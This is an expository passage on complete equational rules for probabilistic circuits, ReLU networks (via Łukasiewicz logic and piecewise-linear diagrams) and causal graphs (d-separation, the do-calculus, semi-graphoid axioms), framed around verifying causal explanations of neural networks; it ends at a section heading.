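The completeness proof again brings every circuit into a standard shape. For a circuit with one output, this happens in two stages. Take a noisy wire that flips its input x with probability 0.2, which one can draw as an XOR of x and a coin. The rules first move all the coins into the guards of if-then-else gates, so that the circuit becomes a random choice between deterministic circuits. They then replace this choice with one coin for each row of the input table:

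```
  x XOR coin 0.2
= if(coin 0.2, ¬x, x)
= (¬x ∧ coin 0.2) ∨ (x ∧ coin 0.8)
```

The last line is the normal form, where we can read directly that the output is 1 with probability 0.2 if x = 0 and 0.8 if x = 1. With n inputs, the normal form has 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ coins. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, it is the same as the Boolean normal form.

In normal form, a circuit with several outputs produces them one at a time, each depending on the inputs and the earlier outputs. For example, a fair toss copied onto two wires and two separate fair tosses both have coin ½ as their first output. The second output of the copied toss always equals the first, while the second output of the separate tosses is coin ½ whether the first is 0 or 1. The normal forms differ, so the two circuits are not equal. If an earlier output never takes a certain value, the probabilities of later outputs given that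 value could be anything. To keep the normal form unique, Piedeleu and colleagues set all the remaining outputs to 0 in such cases.

Like Backens's stabilizer proof, this proof builds the circuit one generator at a time. Attaching a coin to an input is the hardest case, because it mixes the distributions for the input's two values. The exchange rule does this mixing row by row.

A normal form with m inputs and n outputs contains 2ᵐ(2ⁿ − 1) coins. A table of the output probabilities for each input has the same number of free parameters, so the normal form is no more compact than the table.

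*Parametric Iteration in Resource Theories* (Di Giorgio, Sobocinski and Voorneveld, 2025) proves completeness again with different rules, in which if-then-else is a basic gate. Its normal form is a decision tree that branches on each input bit and ends in a sorted list of possible outputs with their probabilities. *Tapes as Stochastic Matrices of String Diagrams* (2026) gives a third set of rules for the same circuits. The completeness result is fairly safe to build on because several groups have proved it in different ways.

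### Adding a box for observations

Probabilistic programs also need a way to use evidence. Piedeleu and colleagues add a conditioning box that takes two bits, outputs their common value if they agree, and fails if they don't. The probabilities in a table can then add up to less than 1, and the axiom f ; discard = discard no longer holds for every circuit. Piedeleu and colleagues count two circuits as equal if their tables differ only by a constant factor.

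The factor has to be the same for all inputs. Consider a program that takes a bit x, conditions on "x OR a fair coin" being 1, and outputs 1. If we rescaled its table separately for each x, it would look the same as a program that always outputs 1 without conditioning. But suppose x is 1 with probability 0.1. Running the first program raises that probability to 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, while the second leaves it at 0.1.

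The new rules let one calculate with conditioned coins. In particular, one can derive

condition(coin p, coin q) = coin pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

for all p and q strictly between 0 and 1. This proves that a trick by John von Neumann for getting a fair toss out of a biased coin works. Toss the coin twice, start over if the results are the same, and otherwise keep the first result. As a circuit, this is a coin conditioned to agree with the negation of a second toss:

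```
  condition(coin p, NOT coin p)
= condition(coin p, coin (1 − p))         by negation
= coin p(1 − p) / (2p(1 − p)) = coin ½
```

The derivation is the same for every p, so you can use the trick without knowing the coin's bias. But the derivation doesn't show how many tosses the trick takes. With p = 0.9, two tosses differ only 18% of the time, and the convention about constant factors hides this number.

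The completeness proof for the whole language first bends all inputs into outputs, as in the stabilizer proof. It then removes the conditioning boxes one by one. This leaves either a circuit of gates and coins, which already has a normal form, or a circuit that always fails.

In 2026 Bonchi and Cioffo gave complete axioms for the stricter notion of equality, which keeps the constant factor. The Advanced Research + Invention Agency's Safeguarded AI programme partly funded the work. Some of the 2024 rules are false under this notion. Under one of them, conditioning a bit on matching a fair coin flip has no effect, but the two match only half the time, so the conditioning introduces a factor of 1/2. The new proof translates circuits into tape diagrams, which have separate notations for variables side by side and for alternatives. One of the axioms is a cancellation law, which infers one equation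 from another, so a proof may involve more than replacing parts of a diagram with equal ones. *Convex Biproducts, Stochastic Matrices and Tape Diagrams* (2026) also uses tape diagrams to axiomatise probabilistic Boolean circuits.

*A Complete Diagrammatic Calculus for Conditional Gaussian Mixtures* (2025) adds wires that carry normally distributed real numbers to circuits whose wires carry bits. It combines the known complete rules for each type of wire with rules for how the two types interact.

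### Explanations with finitely many values

Suppose that every variable in a network and in its causal explanation has finitely many values, and that all the tables, including the one for τ, are given. Each side of the consistency equation is then a stochastic matrix, with open wires for the variables that an intervention sets. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) notes that deterministic processes on finite sets are a special case of such matrices, so an ordinary network qualifies. If we code all the values in bits, both sides become circuits of gates and coins, so Piedeleu and colleagues' rules can derive the equation whenever it is true.

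This is an inference from their theorem, since their paper is about probabilistic programs, not abstraction. If it is right, completeness for finite explanations requires no new rules. The conditioning box isn't needed either, because an intervention replaces a mechanism instead of selecting the runs in which a variable has some value. If nothing in the network or the explanation is random, the rules for Boolean circuits are enough.

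In the voting example, the count for a group of 33 people has 34 possible values. Encoding it in bits takes six, which provide 64 codes, so 30 codes are invalid. Two circuits might agree on all the valid codes but differ on the invalid ones, and then no derivation would connect them. Attaching a small circuit to each input prevents this by leaving valid codes unchanged and turning every invalid code into a fixed valid one. The coded circuits are then equal exactly when the original tables are.

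Piedeleu and colleagues discuss a different code, called one-hot, which uses one wire for each value and sets exactly one wire to 1. They point out that it preserves sequential composition but not plain wires or parallel composition. They suggest fixing this by attaching to each set a map much like the filter above, but do not work out the details.

The probabilities also have to be exact fractions, because rules such as regrouping involve division, and rounding would cause the same problem as rounding angles in the ZX-calculus.

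The toy network offers a test. Its hidden unit is h = ReLU(a + b − 1), and showing that h equals a AND b took four cases earlier. Write a + b − 1 as a two-bit number in the usual computer code, in which 11 stands for −1. Its sign bit is ¬(a ∨ b), and its low bit is 1 when a and b are equal. ReLU keeps the low bit only if the sign bit is 0. This gives

```
  h = ((a ∧ b) ∨ (¬a ∧ ¬b)) ∧ (a ∨ b)
    = (a ∧ b ∧ (a ∨ b)) ∨ (¬a ∧ ¬b ∧ (a ∨ b))     by distributivity
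    = (a ∧ b) ∨ 0                                  by absorption; x ∧ ¬x = 0
    = a ∧ b
```

Similar steps turn the output layer into h OR c when h is 0 or 1. So the Boolean rules prove the two local equations that the derivation by sliding τ had to assume.

The test works only because the circuit for h came from the arithmetic. If someone had drawn the circuit from a table of the unit's outputs on all four inputs, the table would already have settled the question. For larger networks, evaluating every input isn't possible. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, about 10²³⁶, and the normal form of a circuit that classifies them has one coin for each image.

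The circuit is far smaller than its normal form. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes up to 64 AND gates, plus more gates for the additions, so a network with a million weights becomes a circuit with something like tens of millions of gates. A computer can easily store this circuit, but the derivation from the completeness proof still converts it to the normal form.

Working at the level of bits also loses structure that people use to reason about networks. A weighted sum of 100 inputs takes one line of algebra but thousands of gates. Computers round the results of most arithmetic on fractions, so u + (v + w) and (u + v) + w can differ in the last digit. An explanation that is exactly right for real numbers may therefore fail for the network as it runs, unless τ ignores such differences. A derivation for 8-bit numbers also does not apply to the same network with 16-bit numbers, because that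 is a different circuit.

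## Complete rules for ReLU networks

Translating a network into bits replaces every weighted sum with thousands of gates. Łukasiewicz logic, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, keeps the sums. It is a many-valued logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). It has three operations:

```
x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)          or
x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)      and
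¬x    = 1 − x                  not
```

On the values 0 and 1, these are the Boolean operations. Between 0 and 1 they can give surprising results, such as ½ ⊕ ½ = 1 and ½ ⊙ ½ = 0.

ReLU units can compute all three, because x ⊙ y = ReLU(x + y − 1) and x ⊕ y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). In the toy network, the hidden unit h = ReLU(a + b − 1) equals a ⊙ b, even for fractional inputs. The output layer computes h ⊕ c, so the whole network computes (a ⊙ b) ⊕ c.

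Zhang and Bölcskei turn this correspondence into complete rules for ReLU networks. Their basic theorem covers networks with integer weights whose output stays between 0 and 1 on the unit cube, the set of inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. The networks must also be non-degenerate, which excludes certain useless units. Two such networks compute the same function on the unit cube if and only if one can be derived from the other using the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic.

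### Axioms from the 1950s

Most of the axioms come in pairs:

| For ⊕ | For ⊙ |
|---|---|
| x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x | x ⊙ y = y ⊙ x |
| x ⊕ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z | x ⊙ (y ⊙ z) = (x ⊙ y) ⊙ z |
| x ⊕ ¬x = 1 | x ⊙ ¬x = 0 |
| x ⊕ 1 = 1 | x ⊙ 0 = 0 |
| x ⊕ 0 = x | x ⊙ 1 = x |
| ¬(x ⊕ y) = ¬x ⊙ ¬y | ¬(x ⊙ y) = ¬x ⊕ ¬y |
| (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x | (x ⊕ ¬y) ⊙ y = (y ⊕ ¬x) ⊙ x |

The remaining two are ¬¬x = x and ¬0 = 1. In the bottom row, both sides of the left equation equal max(x, y), and both sides of the right equal min(x, y). The Boolean law x ⊕ x = x is missing because it fails at ½. Adding it turns the list into axioms for Boolean algebra.

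The Boolean completeness proof lists the rows of a truth table, which is impossible here because the unit cube has infinitely many points. C. C. Chang proved completeness algebraically in papers of 1958 and 1959, showing that the axioms derive every true equation between formulas. Robert McNaughton had already shown in 1951 that the formulas denote exactly the continuous functions from the unit cube to the interval from 0 to 1 that consist of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. ReLU networks with integer weights and outputs in that interval compute the same functions. So the hardest part of the 2026 theorem was more than 65 years old, and the new work was translating between networks and formulas, much as Ng and Wang completed the ZX-calculus by translating into an existing calculus.

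### From a network to formulas and back

Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, developed the first half of this translation and published a Python implementation. Their method first replaces ReLU with a clipped version, σ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), whose output is always a truth value. If a unit's input never exceeds 1, σ gives the same output as ReLU. If the input can reach 3, three clipped units can replace the ReLU, since ReLU(t) = σ(t) + σ(t − 1) + σ(t − 2) for t up to 3.

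The next step finds a formula for each unit by removing one variable at a time. Let f be the weighted sum that feeds the unit, and let x be a variable with positive weight in f. Then

σ(f) = (σ(f − x) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(f − x + 1)

and both σ terms on the right contain one copy of x fewer. For negative weights, σ(f) = ¬σ(1 − f) reverses the signs first. A unit with three inputs shows how this works:

```
  σ(x − y + z − 1)
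= (σ(z − y − 1) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(z − y)     removing x
= (0 ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(z − y)                z − y − 1 is never positive
= x ⊙ (z ⊙ ¬y)                      σ(z − y) is z ⊙ ¬y
```

The same procedure avoids the 2¹⁰⁰ cases that a unit with 100 binary inputs seemed to require. For the unit ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ − 99), each removal leaves one σ term that is always 0, and after 99 removals the formula is x₁ ⊙ … ⊙ x₁₀₀. The proven bound on the number of variable occurrences in the formula grows exponentially with the size of the weights. It is 2ᵐ − 1, where m is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

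One can then substitute the formulas into one another, layer by layer, until a single formula describes the whole network. This loses the architecture. For example, these two networks compute the same function for x between 0 and 1:

```
ReLU(ReLU(4x − 3) + ReLU(2x − 1) − 1)
ReLU(3·ReLU(2x − 1) − 2)
```

Both produce a formula that joins six copies of x with ⊙, and the two formulas differ only in their brackets. In the 2026 paper, Zhang and Bölcskei therefore stop before the substitution and keep what they call a substitution graph, which is the layered graph of the clipped network with one formula at each unit. A construction algorithm turns such a graph back into a network. If the original network was non-degenerate, the algorithm recovers it exactly, weights included. Non-degeneracy imposes these conditions on every hidden unit:

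- Its output is positive for some values of its inputs and 0 for others.
- No other unit in its layer computes the same function of the same inputs.
- At least one of its outgoing weights is not 0.

The derivation, which comes between extraction and construction, uses three operations on graphs: rewriting the formula at one node with an axiom, collapsing a layer by substituting its formulas into the next, and expanding a node into two layers. Two networks that compute max(x, y), one as ReLU(x − y) + y and the other as ReLU(y − x) + x, show why collapsing is necessary. Their formulas are the two sides of the bottom-left axiom, apart from some rearrangement, but each formula is spread over two layers. One must therefore collapse the hidden layer before applying the axiom and expand the result afterwards.

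Midway through this derivation, one node carries max(x, y), which no single ReLU unit computes, so the intermediate graph is not a network. Zhang and Bölcskei therefore define derivability between networks as derivability between their extracted graphs, and only the first and last graphs in a derivation have to be networks. ZX-derivations between circuits can likewise pass through diagrams that are not circuits.

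### Symmetries within a layer and across layers

Mathematicians have usually studied the same question in terms of symmetries, which are changes to a network that preserve its function. The simplest symmetries reorder the units within a layer, or multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Others use the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. In *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, Ramakrishnan (2026) proves that for networks with one hidden layer, this identity is the only source of symmetries beyond a short list of obvious ones.

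Networks that use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU have only single-layer symmetries, however deep they are. Vlačić and Bölcskei proved in 2021 that these all come from the identity tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), work from 1992 and 1993 had already shown, under certain conditions, that two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same architecture and weights, apart from the order of the units and some signs. The 2021 framework also covers other activation functions. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) describes it as exhaustive except where a non-trivial network computes the constant 0.

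Deep ReLU networks fall under that exception, as this equation shows:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Both sides clip x to the range from 0 to 1, so subtracting one from the other gives 0. The network on the left has two hidden layers and the one on the right has one. No sequence of single-layer changes can connect them, because such changes never alter the number of layers. The axioms connect them in three steps. Extraction gives ¬¬x for the left side and x ⊙ ¬0 for the right, and

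```
  ¬¬x
= x             by ¬¬x = x
= x ⊙ 1         by x ⊙ 1 = x, read backwards
= x ⊙ ¬0        by ¬0 = 1, read backwards
```

The derivation is short because both sides equal x on the unit interval, where the inner ReLU on the left never clips its input. Zhang and Bölcskei call such a symmetry pseudo-deep. ReLU(x − 1) is also always 0 on this interval, so the right-hand network is degenerate. The derivation still works because non-degeneracy is needed only for recovering a network exactly from its graph. On a wider interval, such as −1 to 2, every unit in both networks is on for some inputs and off for others.

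The genuinely deep symmetries come from the associative laws and the axioms for max and min. Written with ReLUs, associativity of ⊙ is

ReLU(x + ReLU(y + z − 1) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(x + y − 1) + z − 1)

where the inner units switch on and off within the unit cube.

Derivations can also remove parts of a network that do nothing. In another of Zhang and Bölcskei's examples, one branch computes x ⊙ y. A second branch takes ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y), which are ¬x ⊙ y and x ⊙ ¬y, and combines them with ⊙. The output joins the two branches with ⊕:

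```
  (x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y))
= (x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y))    by reordering and regrouping
= (x ⊙ y) ⊕ (0 ⊙ 0)                  by x ⊙ ¬x = 0
= (x ⊙ y) ⊕ 0                        by x ⊙ 0 = 0
= x ⊙ y                              by x ⊕ 0 = x
```

The second branch is dead and can be deleted. ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y) can't both be positive, and the derivation proves that this makes the branch redundant for every input. No unit in the branch looks useless in isolation, since the unit that combines these two terms would respond if both were 1.

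Complete rules do not by themselves describe all the networks that compute a given function. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives such a description for a narrower class, networks with two hidden layers and a bottleneck. For all but exceptional choices of weights, it describes every setting of the weights that gives the same function, and it provides a fast test of whether two settings do. The paper also constructs networks in which the function of each pair of consecutive layers fixes its weights, up to reordering and rescaling, while the function of the whole network does not, so looking at one layer at a time can't reveal all the symmetries.

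### Fractional weights and coarse inputs

Trained networks rarely have integer weights. Other weights require further operations in the logic, and for each extension logicians had already proved completeness:

| Networks | Addition to the logic | Completeness theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Integer weights | None | Chang, 1958 and 1959 |
| Integer weights, inputs restricted to multiples of 1/k | Further axioms, such as "k + 1 copies of x joined by ⊕ equal k copies" | Grigolia, 1977 |
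| Rational weights | Division by every whole number, with two axioms for each | Gerla, 2001 |
| Real weights | Multiplication by every number from 0 to 1, with four axioms | Di Nola and Leuştean, 2014 |

With real weights, each input can have any bounded range, not just 0 to 1, because one can shift and rescale the inputs and the output to fit the unit interval and absorb the change into the first and last layers.

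The second row of the table matters for networks that people can test on only finitely many inputs. When k = 1, the inputs are bits and the rules are those of Boolean algebra. When k = 256, two networks can agree on every multiple of 1/256 but differ in between, so a derivation that uses the additional axioms for one grid may not be valid on a finer one.

### Piecewise-linear relations as string diagrams

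Łukasiewicz formulas are text, but a string-diagram calculus for functions made of linear pieces has existed since 2021. Boisseau and Piedeleu (2021), in *Graphical Piecewise-Linear Algebra*, designed it with electronic circuits in mind. Its diagrams denote relations, meaning constraints on the values that the wires carry, so no wire has to be an input or an output. The generators can force several wires to carry the same value, make the values on the left and on the right add up to the same total, multiply by a fixed number, supply the constant 1, or require that x ≥ y. A diagram can also be a union of alternatives. ReLU is a union of two:

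y = ReLU(x) means (x ≥ 0 and y = x) or (x ≤ 0 and y = 0)

For diagrams without unions, complete rules already existed. Boisseau and Piedeleu prove that one more axiom makes the rules complete for unions as well. It states that every number is at least 0 or at most 0. To derive ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, for example, one uses the axiom to split the diagram into two cases:

```
x ≥ 0:    x − 0    = x
x ≤ 0:    0 − (−x) = x
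```

Both cases give x, and applying the axiom in reverse rejoins them. The completeness proof similarly cuts the space of values along every plane that appears in either diagram, so that both diagrams become unions of pieces bounded by the same planes. It then compares the pieces. Each additional ReLU can double the number of pieces, and Boisseau and Piedeleu consider explicit proofs impractical for non-trivial circuits.

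They note that their diagrams can represent every ReLU network, and leave reasoning about networks to future work. But their theorem already implies that the rules derive every true equation between ReLU networks, since two networks that compute the same function also denote the same relation. This holds for real weights and unbounded inputs, with no condition on degenerate units. Their completeness result therefore predates Zhang and Bölcskei's. Zhang and Bölcskei's calculus adds a close link to the architecture, since each unit has its own formula and a network can be read back from its graph.

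The relational calculus has two features that would suit causal explanations. Attaching the union of "equal to 0" and "equal to 1" to a wire restricts it to bits, which supplies the separate type of wire that the toy network's local equations needed. The completeness theorem also covers inclusions, where one diagram allows every combination of values that the other allows. An inclusion can express that a network's output never differs from the explanation's by more than 0.1.

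### When the function is right and the mechanism is wrong

For interpretability, the main objection to both calculi is that their rules preserve only the input-output function. Of the two networks for max(x, y), one computes how far x exceeds y and adds the result to y, while the other computes how far y exceeds x and adds the result to x. If someone sets the hidden difference to 0, the first network outputs y and the second outputs x. Since the axioms derive one network from the other, we can't use derivability to tell which of the two accounts describes a given network.

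The toy network has the same problem. Its rival explanation, (a OR c) AND (b OR c), corresponds to the network

y = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − a − c) − ReLU(1 − b − c))

which agrees with the toy network on all eight binary inputs. The rules for binary inputs therefore connect the two networks, even though no unit of the toy network computes a OR c. On the full unit cube they come apart, since a = b = 0 and c = ½ gives ½ in the toy network and 0 in the other. But that is no argument against the rival as an explanation, because it makes a claim only about true and false inputs.

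The objection is weaker for tanh networks. If two tanh networks compute the same function and meet the conditions of the uniqueness theorems, they have the same units, up to order and sign. For ReLU networks, the function determines less of the mechanism.

One reply is to keep the rules and change the equation. A network with one of Lorenz and Tull's open wires is still a ReLU network, so a claim about the effect of setting a unit becomes a claim that two functions are equal, and the completeness theorems apply to it. For the max networks, opening the difference d gives d + y and d + x. These are different functions, so sound rules can't derive one from the other.

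With h open, the toy network computes ReLU(h + c) − ReLU(h + c − 1), and the explanation "Z OR c" becomes h ⊕ c. Extraction turns the first into the second by removing one variable:

```
  ReLU(h + c) − ReLU(h + c − 1)
= σ(h + c)                         h + c is never negative
= (σ(c) ⊕ h) ⊙ σ(c + 1)            removing h
= (c ⊕ h) ⊙ 1 = h ⊕ c
```

This proves the explanation correct for every h between 0 and 1, including h = ½ and c = 0, where the explanation now also predicts ½.

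If someone defends the rival by pairing its variable P = a OR c with h, then with h open the rival predicts h ⊙ (b ⊕ c). At h = 0 and c = 1 this is 0, but the network outputs 1, so the equation is false and has no derivation. This refutes only that choice of τ, and rejecting the rival entirely still requires the earlier argument that no function of the network's internal values gives P.

The reply has some conditions. Opening a wire can push the output out of range, as when d and y are both 1 and d + y is 2, so one may have to rescale. The explanation and τ must also consist of linear pieces. A τ that rounds to the nearest of 0 and 1 jumps at ½, and neither calculus can express that jump exactly, although a steep slope gives the same results on a finite grid of values. An equation is a test of only the variables whose wires it opens. Two networks can agree for every setting of h and still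 differ in units whose wires were not opened, which is acceptable only if the explanation makes no claim about those units.

### Rounding, attention and normalisation

Requiring bounded inputs is a mild restriction in practice, because a ReLU network with bounded inputs also has bounded internal values. Requiring exact arithmetic is a more serious restriction. Computers store weights as rational numbers, so the theorem for rational weights covers the stored network. But a running network rounds its intermediate results, and rounded addition is not associative, as the axioms require. Rounding is not a problem when all weights are integers and all inputs are multiples of 1/k, because every intermediate value is then a multiple of 1/k.

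Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain layers that fall outside both calculi. An attention layer multiplies pairs of values that depend on the input, and a product such as x · x has a curved graph. The layer then applies softmax, which uses exponentials. A normalisation layer divides a layer's values by a measure of their spread. Many language models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU.

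In a transformer with ReLU units, the rules apply to the feed-forward blocks between the attention layers. One could include attention as a box with unspecified contents, as in a free Markov category, and derive equations that hold whatever the box computes. Such derivations are sound, but the theorems for ReLU networks don't guarantee that every true equation about the whole model can be derived this way.

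The other option is to replace the curved functions with linear pieces. Boisseau and Piedeleu point out that piecewise-linear relations can approximate any smooth shape in a bounded region as closely as one likes. A derivation would then apply to the approximation, and someone would have to bound the difference between the approximation and the real model separately.

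## Rules for causal graphs: where complete systems exist and where none can

The calculi for circuits and ReLU networks require knowing the gates or the weights. Often a researcher knows only the causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, and has no probabilities to put in the boxes. A claim that rests on the graph alone must be true for every choice of probabilities. Complete methods for such claims have existed for decades when there is only one graph, but no complete set of rules can exist for two graphs over the same variables.

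### Independence in a single graph

The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows into it. A probability distribution fits a graph without cycles if it is the product of one factor for each variable, namely the probability of that variable given its parents. Such a graph is the structure of a Bayesian network, or Bayes net. It forces some variables to be independent. X and Y are independent given Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if

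P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z)

for all values, so someone who already knows Z learns nothing about Y from X.

A criterion called d-separation identifies these independences from three patterns. In a chain X → Z → Y or a fork X ← Z → Y, knowing Z makes X and Y independent. In a collider X → Z ← Y, X and Y start out independent, but knowing Z can make them dependent. For example, two separate coin tosses are independent, but if a lamp lights up exactly when they match, someone who sees the lamp and one toss can work out the other. In a larger graph, a set Z blocks a path between X and Y if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider whose middle variable is neither in Z nor an ancestor of anything in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then X ⊥ Y | Z.

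Fritz and Klingler (2023), in *The d-Separation Criterion in Categorical Probability*, give a version for string diagrams that treats colliders like everything else. It starts from a diagram with one box for each variable and takes three steps:

1. Discard every output that the question does not mention, and remove the boxes that become useless.
2. Cut the wires in Z.
3. Check whether anything still connects X to Y.

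Take this graph:

```
      Z
    ↙   ↘
   X     Y
    ↘   ↙
      W
```

To test X ⊥ Y | Z, we discard W, which removes its box, and cut Z's wire. Nothing then connects X to Y, so they are independent given Z. To test X ⊥ Y | Z, W, we have to keep W's box and cut the wires of Z and W. The box still connects X to Y, so the graph doesn't guarantee independence.

For a single graph, d-separation is sound and complete. It finds exactly the independences that hold in every distribution that fits the graph, and it does so in time proportional to the number of arrows, as Li (2024) notes in *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies*. Fritz and Klingler prove a converse: a distribution fits the graph if it has all the independences that d-separation finds, and it is enough to check that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents.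 Their proof uses the Markov-category axioms and assumes that a box's outputs can always be generated one after another, so it also covers continuous variables and models that only distinguish possible from impossible outcomes. The converse requires that each box appear only once in the diagram. The diagrams for interchange interventions contain several copies of the same model, so only soundness applies to them.

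### The do-calculus

Judea Pearl's do-calculus (1995) answers a different question about one graph. Someone has observed a system without disturbing it and wants to know what would happen if a person set a variable. Write P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets X to x, and P(y | x) for its probability when X merely happens to be x. There are three rules:

```
1.   P(y | do(x), z, w)      =   P(y | do(x), w)
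2.   P(y | do(x), do(z), w)  =   P(y | do(x), z, w)
3.   P(y | do(x), do(z), w)  =   P(y | do(x), w)
```

Rule 1 drops an observation, rule 2 replaces an action with an observation, and rule 3 drops an action. Each rule applies if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the graph that remains after deleting certain arrows. Rule 1 requires deleting the arrows into X. Rule 2 also requires deleting the arrows out of Z. Rule 3 requires deleting the arrows into X, and then the arrows into those members of Z that are not ancestors of W in the remaining graph.

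Suppose that Z is the severity of an illness, X is whether a patient gets a treatment, and Y is whether the patient recovers. Severity influences both treatment and recovery, and treatment influences recovery. The rules express the effect of treatment in terms of observed frequencies:

```
  P(y | do(x))
= Σ P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))     by the laws of probability
= Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | do(x))         by rule 2
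= Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)                 by rule 3
```

The sums have one term for each value z of Z. Rule 2 applies because, without the arrow from X to Y, the only path between them is the fork at Z, which conditioning on Z blocks. Rule 3 applies because, without the arrow into X, the only path from X to Z runs through the collider Y.

Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with treatment and 30% without it. Among mild cases, 90% recover with treatment and 70% without it. Then 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 62% of untreated patients, because the treated group contains more severe cases. The formula gives a recovery rate of ½ · 50% + ½ · 90% = 70% if everyone is treated, and ½ · 30% + ½ · 70% = 50% if nobody is.

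In 2006 Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta proved that the do-calculus is complete. If the graph and the observed probabilities determine the effect of an action, then the three rules and the laws of probability are enough to derive a formula for it. The graph may contain unobserved variables. If severity is one of them, no formula exists, and two small models show why. In both, a hidden fair coin determines X. In one model the same coin also determines Y, while in the other Y copies X. X and Y always agree in both models, so the observed data look the same. But if someone sets X to 1, Y is 1 only half the time in the first model and always in the second.

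Yin and Zhang found simpler rules that are jointly as strong as Pearl's. They leave out the additional observations w and replace d-separation with conditions on treks. A forward trek from Z to Y is a directed path from Z to Y. A backward trek is a directed path from Y to Z, or a pair of directed paths that lead to Z and Y from a common cause. If Z and Y are sets of variables, only treks with no other members of either set along the way count. One may then

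- drop the observation z if every trek of either kind passes through X,
- replace do(z) with z if every backward trek passes through X, and
- drop do(z) if every forward trek passes through X.

Colliders don't appear in these conditions. In the medical example, Pearl's rule 2 replaced do(x) with x while keeping the observation z. The simpler rules need two steps for this, which both exchange an action and an observation:

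P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | x, z)

To prove that nothing is missing, Yin and Zhang recover the basic property of causal graphs, that a variable v depends only on its parents among all its non-descendants:

```
  P(v | non-descendants)
= P(v | do(non-descendants))     actions for observations
= P(v | do(parents))             dropping actions
= P(v | parents)                 observations for actions
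```

The same argument works after any intervention, and everything in Pearl's calculus follows from this property and the laws of probability. In a free Markov category, where the boxes are left uninterpreted, the trek conditions for replacing and dropping actions are necessary as well as sufficient. But its diagrams lead only from causes to effects. If x causes y, no diagram represents the probability of x given y, so reasoning from effects back to causes requires the laws of probability.

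The do-calculus infers the effects of interventions from data collected without intervening. Researchers rarely need it for neural networks, because they can set a hidden unit and run the network. Its rule for dropping actions can still save work by identifying units whose settings can't affect a given output.

Counterfactual questions have complete axioms too. David Galles and Pearl proposed three in 1998:

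- Effectiveness: after someone sets X to x, X equals x.
- Composition: if setting X to x makes W equal w, then also setting W to w changes nothing else.
- Reversibility: if setting X and W gives Y the value y, and setting X and Y to these values gives W the value it had, then setting X alone gives Y the value y.

Reversibility is needed as a separate rule only for systems with feedback, because it follows from composition in graphs without cycles. In 2000 Joseph Halpern gave complete axioms for models without feedback, for models whose equations always have exactly one solution, and, in a richer language, for arbitrary equations. In the toy network, the input (1, 1, 0) makes h equal 1, so by composition, setting h to 1 on that input leaves the output unchanged, whatever the units compute.

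### Combining two graphs

A distribution that fits the graph X → Y → Z has X ⊥ Z | Y, and one that fits X → Z ← Y has X ⊥ Y. If a distribution fits both graphs, X is independent of the pair (Y, Z). In particular, X ⊥ Z, although neither graph implies this by itself. Running d-separation on each graph and merging the lists of independences can therefore miss some that the two graphs jointly imply.

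Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz proposed axioms for deriving such consequences, which are known as the semi-graphoid axioms:

| Axiom | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | X ⊥ Y given Z | Y ⊥ X given Z |
| Decomposition | X ⊥ (Y, W) given Z | X ⊥ Y given Z |
| Weak union | X ⊥ (Y, W) given Z | X ⊥ Y given (Z, W) |
| Contraction | X ⊥ Y given Z, and X ⊥ W given (Z, Y) | X ⊥ (Y, W) given Z |

The example is an instance of contraction. Milan Studený first showed that these axioms are incomplete, and in 1992 that no finite list of such axioms is complete. A family of true rules illustrates the difficulty. The simplest interesting one has three premises:

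A ⊥ B₁ | B₂,  A ⊥ B₂ | B₃  and  A ⊥ B₃ | B₁  imply  A ⊥ B₂ | B₁.

The proof uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures in bits how much B reveals about A. It is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when A and B are independent. What B₁ reveals about A beyond B₂ is I(A; B₁ | B₂) = I(A; B₁B₂) − I(A; B₂). Going once around the ring of Bs gives

```
  I(A; B₁ | B₂) + I(A; B₂ | B₃) + I(A; B₃ | B₁)
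= I(A; B₁B₂) + I(A; B₂B₃) + I(A; B₃B₁) − I(A; B₁) − I(A; B₂) − I(A; B₃)
= I(A; B₂ | B₁) + I(A; B₃ | B₂) + I(A; B₁ | B₃)
```

The premises make the first line 0, so the last line is also 0. None of its terms is negative, so each must be 0. The same proof works for a ring of any length, and no finite list of axioms yields the rules for all lengths.

This result alone would not be a serious obstacle. The rules for quantum circuits also include an infinite family, but a machine can easily recognise its members. Someone might have found an infinite list of rules for independence that a machine could recognise.

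### Independence statements that encode a computation

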